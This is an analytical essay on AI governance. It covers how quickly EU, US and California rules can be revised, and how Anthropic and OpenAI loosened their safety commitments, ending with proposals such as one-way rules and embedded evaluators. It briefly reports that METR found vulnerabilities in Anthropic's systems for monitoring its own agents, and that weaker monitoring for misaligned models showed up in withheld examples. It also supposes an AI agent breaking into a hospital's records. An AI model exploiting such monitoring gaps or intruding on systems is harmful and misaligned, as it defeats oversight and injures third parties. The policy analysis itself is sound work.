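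A deadline can force legislators to decide without ensuring that they decide well. The fixed starting date for the high-risk duties made Parliament and the Council act within about eight months, but they used that time to agree to move the date.

### How much could change in the meantime

The table shows how much AI agents' time horizons (the length of tasks they can complete) would grow during each procedure if they kept doubling every 3.6 months. It uses the same growth formula as the safety margins for capability thresholds.

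| Procedure | Who starts it | Who decides | Time | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections to a delegated act | Commission | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | 3 to 6 months | 1.8 to 3.2 times |
| Amendment under a deadline (the Omnibus) | Commission | Parliament and Council | 8 months | About 5 times |
| First code of practice | AI Office | Commission assesses it, companies choose whether to sign | 9 months | About 6 times |
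| SB 53's review | Technology department | California Legislature | 12 months, or 24 until a change applies | 10 or 100 times |
| The original AI Act | Commission | Parliament and Council | 39 months | About 1,800 times |
| First harmonised standard for high-risk AI | Commission | CEN and CENELEC write it, Commission publishes the reference | 41 months | About 2,700 times |
| Review of Annex III's areas | Commission | Parliament and Council | 48 months | About 10,000 times |

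These figures describe what could happen if each procedure began now. Horizons grew more slowly when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, so the figures don't describe past growth. The delegated act's three to six months exclude the time the Commission needs to write it. The 16-month postponement of the Annex III duties isn't a procedure, but the same calculation gives 22-fold growth before they begin.

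The longer figures soon become implausible. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours. Tenfold growth would make that ten working weeks, and hundredfold growth two working years. After 39 months the figure would be about 40 years, or an entire career. METR couldn't pay people to try tasks that long, and very few jobs consist of a single such task.

The doubling time is also uncertain. It could fall further if AI speeds up AI research, or rise if researchers run short of computing power. At the older doubling time of seven months, growth over two years would be elevenfold instead of a hundredfold. The figures for up to a year are therefore useful for planning, while those beyond two years are mainly a reason not to describe what AI can do in rules that take that long to revise.

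### Three proposals in the US Congress

Members of Congress are still deciding how much detail to fix in a federal statute on advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals would not override stronger state laws, so a company might have to follow federal and California rules that change on different schedules.

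| Proposal | What the statute would add | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | What a company must do to make a model safe |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Whether a particular model should be approved |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Whether to limit how fast capabilities may grow |

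The FRONTIER Act has the fewest requirements that could go out of date. But if the government can block a model without binding standards, companies may struggle to predict what it will block. The MONITOR Act would require approval for each new model, so the regulator could use the latest tests without Congress changing the law. The regulator would need enough staff to assess every advanced model, though, and a shortage would delay releases or lead to superficial checks.

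The liability rules in the SAFE AI Act could stay valid longest, because they don't depend on predicting what models will be able to do. If an agent broke into a hospital's records in a way nobody had foreseen, the hospital could still claim compensation. But liability applies only after harm has happened, and a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. Most of the bill's measures would also not take effect for 18 months, long enough for 32-fold growth at the recent rate.

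### What delegation gains and costs

The usual argument for delegation is that regulators and standards bodies are faster than legislators and know more about the technology. The EU evidence on speed is mixed. Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk duties in about eight months, while CEN and CENELEC took 41 months to produce the first of several standards. The comparison isn't quite fair, because writing a technical standard is much harder than changing a date, but it does show that a legislature can't assume specialists will deliver the details on time.

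Specialists' knowledge is a better reason to delegate. Members of Parliament are unlikely to know how to test whether a reviewer can stop an agent safely, and the engineers who do know often work for companies that sell agents. This gives the companies influence over their own rules. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed a July 2025 complaint from a non-governmental organisation. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the organisation argued that big technology companies prevailed in the standards work and that the joint committee's membership and minutes were not public.

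The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry in November 2026 without finding maladministration, noting that the Commission had taken concrete steps, but asked it to improve transparency. Publishing the members' names and employers would be a modest improvement. Outsiders could see who had argued for a weaker test, and the committee could keep the engineers it needs. A group such as a tenants' association would still need money to send someone to the meetings for three years.

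Delegation can also make the law less predictable. Suppose the letting agency's supplier needs eight months to prepare for a conformity assessment. If the Commission changed the high-risk requirements every six months with immediate effect, the supplier would never be ready for the current version. Longer notice would help, but the technology would have more time to change before the new requirements applied. Frequent revision therefore suits details a firm can adjust quickly, such as a reporting form or a set of test questions, better than requirements that affect how it builds the product.

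Finally, both enforcing and revising the rules require staff. The Omnibus makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. It requires "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. The Commission could move the compute threshold a few months after choosing a new one, but to choose it, staff would need to know how much compute recent models used, which developers often keep secret.

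## Who may change a rule, and what prevents its weakening

A manager who can quickly update the letting agency's policy can just as easily raise the AI agent's spending limit the evening before an expensive job. Legislatures are slow partly because many people have to agree, which also makes their laws hard to relax. AI companies can quickly tighten or loosen their safety policies, and OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 each weakened an important promise.

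### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic had, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. If those weren't enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one or delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was adequate.

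Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and seriously try to persuade the US government to act. GovAI notes that the 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". The promise had therefore always been conditional, but many readers thought it was binding, and GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them.

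Version 3.0 dropped the promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still requires the company to delay a model that crosses its automated research threshold if the company has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic must also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are worse. It has no duty to delay in a close race with one careless competitor, the case it worries about, though it would "strongly consider" a pause.

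Anthropic's main reason is that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause for years, so its staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that no model had. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but a requirement this severe can bias the assessment of whether it applies.

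The argument against pausing alone depends on what competitors would do. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind Anthropic would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that pausing while the evidence of danger was still ambiguous would make Anthropic look alarmist. This is plausible, but every company can make the same argument about its competitors, and then nobody pauses even if most want to.

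GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting high risk would alarm people less than a pause would. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk. The reviewers preferred an open change, particularly since Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

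They also point out that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models. This criticism is hard to answer, because a careless competitor is no reason not to promise a minimum number of safety researchers. They add that a company that blames a lack of collective action should press harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

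That month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the dropped promise. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*. Anthropic evidently lost some trust by dropping the promise, but the signatures can't show whether keeping it would have made anyone safer.

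### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI had once promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). The April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework allowed the release of more dangerous models with sufficient safeguards. Under the revision, the company may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

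According to the framework, such a release by another developer would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It must also judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

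Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The AI critic Gary Marcus took the clause to mean that none of OpenAI's safety promises were firm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives a more favorable assessment of the clause, because a company that has to announce any relaxation may find it easier to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. But its author doesn't trust OpenAI to remain more protective than the competitor.

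Even if OpenAI did so, people could be much less safe. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting dangerous help from the competitor's model and a 1% chance of getting it from OpenAI's, and tries both. If the two chances are independent, the attacker succeeds with probability

1 − 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 10.9%

If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until an attacker has an 8% chance of getting past them, it is still more protective than its competitor, but the attacker's chance of getting past at least one company's safeguards rises to 1 − 0.90 × 0.92 ≈ 17.2%. The relaxation would do no harm only if everyone who got past OpenAI's safeguards could have got past the competitor's anyway. The condition about overall risk therefore matters most, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

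### Telling a correction from a retreat

Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad. That is fair, but outsiders often can't see the evidence they would need to do this. They can at least check when the company made the revision, whether it explained the change, and what replaced the old duty.

The timing of Anthropic's rewrite looks bad. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. For a model that could, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and the requirement to make that argument. But Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite since February 2025, and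 Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, which served a similar purpose.

Some of the changes came without an explanation. GovAI found that version 3.0 no longer covered nuclear and radiological weapons or mentioned cyberattacks, and could only guess why. Unless a company gives a reason for a change, such as a test that didn't work, people can't check later whether the change corrected the rule or weakened it.

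A replacement duty should also still carry a penalty if the company fails to meet it. Missing a goal in Anthropic's safety roadmap would embarrass the company and might affect performance reviews, which is a much weaker penalty than having to stop training. Karnofsky replies that people work harder towards a difficult goal they can reach than towards an impossible one. The early results give this some support, since Anthropic had met two of its safety research goals by April. The rewrite seems to have corrected a promise the company was unlikely to keep, but it went further than that correction required.

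### Change logs, approval and notice

Companies write their own change logs and can leave changes out. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accuses the company of ignoring that promise. The 2025 version provides for outside evaluation only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, but none of the change log's 12 entries mentions this change. The log presents the clause about competitors as a way to "clarify" the company's focus.

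A *redline*, which marks every deleted and added word, is harder to slant. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its small updates but not for the February rewrite. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark nearly every word, so someone like GovAI had to compare the two versions by hand. For large revisions, a company could instead publish a table listing each old duty and what happened to it.

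Board approval leaves the decision to people who didn't propose the change. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can't veto a policy change, but both it and the board must approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to justify a risky model by pointing to its competitors. This is a useful check on that argument, which was also behind the February revision.

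OpenAI's board is less involved in routine changes. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can act without the Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse the decision. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework requires and which it only allows or encourages. They reached the conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. It's hard to know how much either board achieves, because outsiders don't hear about the proposals it rejects.

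Advance notice would let outsiders object before a change takes effect, but they rarely get it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to publish changes before they took effect, while version 3.4 also allows it to publish them the same day. California lets large developers publish changes up to 30 days afterwards, but FedRAMP requires cloud providers to warn their customers before a major change.

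### Staff and outside reviewers

Employees may notice when a rule is weakened in practice but its text stays the same. Anthropic lets them report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and to more than one recipient, and sends its board a quarterly summary. In March 2026 it published a revised procedure that also lets staff make informal inquiries. These channels work best when the company has broken its policy. They are less useful after the board deletes a duty, because ignoring that duty is no longer a breach.

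California's SB 53 goes further. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, it protects covered employees from retaliation if they tell the state's attorney general or federal regulators about substantial dangers to public safety, so they don't have to show that their employer broke its own rules. But employees can only report dangers they know about, and since July 2026, Anthropic has only been required to show its unredacted risk reports to 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. That makes leaks less likely, but leaves fewer people able to say that a redaction is misleading.

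Outside review has already produced some results. After reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. For that review, METR read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In another project, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities that reading the policy would not have revealed.

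METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended this work to Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it, so readers who can't see the redacted material still have METR's judgment of whether it mattered.

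Evaluators began working inside the companies in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

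OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Redactions can hide the most important evidence. In an October review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, METR reported that examples withheld from the public led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned of a problem but couldn't judge how serious it was. Delays can also matter, since a finding that appears after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it.

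The comparison with bank examiners slightly overstates the power of embedded evaluators, because examiners have legal powers and a bank can't remove them, while the AI companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily. Karnofsky also says impartial reviewers are hard to find, since many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them. It is too early to know whether embedded evaluators will prevent a bad revision, but they are well placed to notice if a company's practice becomes laxer while its policy stays the same.

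### Laws that make companies follow their own policies

Some voluntary promises now have legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Another law firm, ZwillGen, notes that developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The California Legislature also provided for civil penalties. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties in January 2027. For the EU's code of practice, OpenAI has promised to write a remediation plan if it finds that it hasn't followed its framework.

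These laws make it riskier to break a promise quietly, but they do little to stop a company from withdrawing one. The California Assembly observed that an earlier draft of SB 53 set no particular standards for the companies' plans. A developer can delete a safeguard from its framework, publish a justification and comply with what remains.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet their legal duties. OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework, but the clause about competitors is in its Preparedness Framework, so SB 53 probably wouldn't require the company to justify changing that clause. Legislators could prevent this by specifying what a framework must contain, but more detailed requirements will go out of date sooner.

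### Making rules easier to tighten than to loosen

Under a *one-way rule*, a company could tighten its policy immediately but would need outside consent to loosen it. At the letting agency, any clerk could lower the AI agent's spending ceiling, but the manager could raise it only if two of the flat owners agreed. This arrangement makes sense because the manager benefits when the agent books more repairs, while the owners pay for its mistakes.

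The main objection to a one-way rule is that it locks in mistakes. Anthropic loosened its policy by moving evaluations from every three months to every six, but this may have reduced rushed testing. Karnofsky also worries that the old policy led Anthropic to focus on preventing theft of model weights and neglect more ordinary security work. These problems might have lasted longer if an outsider had been able to block changes.

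A one-way rule could also make companies promise less in the first place. Karnofsky would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had known how strongly people would object to loosening it. A legislature can avoid this by setting the initial minimum itself, but a voluntary policy has no such minimum.

Whether the rule is worth having depends on how often loosening is a retreat. Let r be the share of proposals to loosen that are retreats, b the chance that the outsider blocks one, H the harm it would do, and C the average cost of delaying or refusing a sound proposal. Outside consent is worth requiring if

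r × b × H > (1 − r) × C

Suppose one in five proposals at the letting agency is a retreat that would cost £2,000, and the owners block half of these. Requiring their consent then saves an average of £200 per proposal. If the other four in five are sound changes and delaying each one costs £100, the delays cost an average of £80 per proposal and the rule is worthwhile. If each delay costs £300, the average rises to £240 and the rule loses money. The outsider therefore has to answer quickly. Anthropic already asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days, and a similar deadline could apply to changes in its policy.

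Urgent corrections may be needed even sooner. If a cold week breaks eight boilers, the manager should be able to raise the ceiling for seven days without asking the owners. It would then return to its old level unless they agreed to keep the new one.

Many revisions tighten one duty and loosen another, so companies would also have to submit each part separately. Anthropic could then have introduced its risk reports immediately in February 2026, while an outside reviewer considered whether it should drop its promise to pause. A reviewer who shared GovAI's view might well have approved the change, but could have asked for minimum safety staffing in return.
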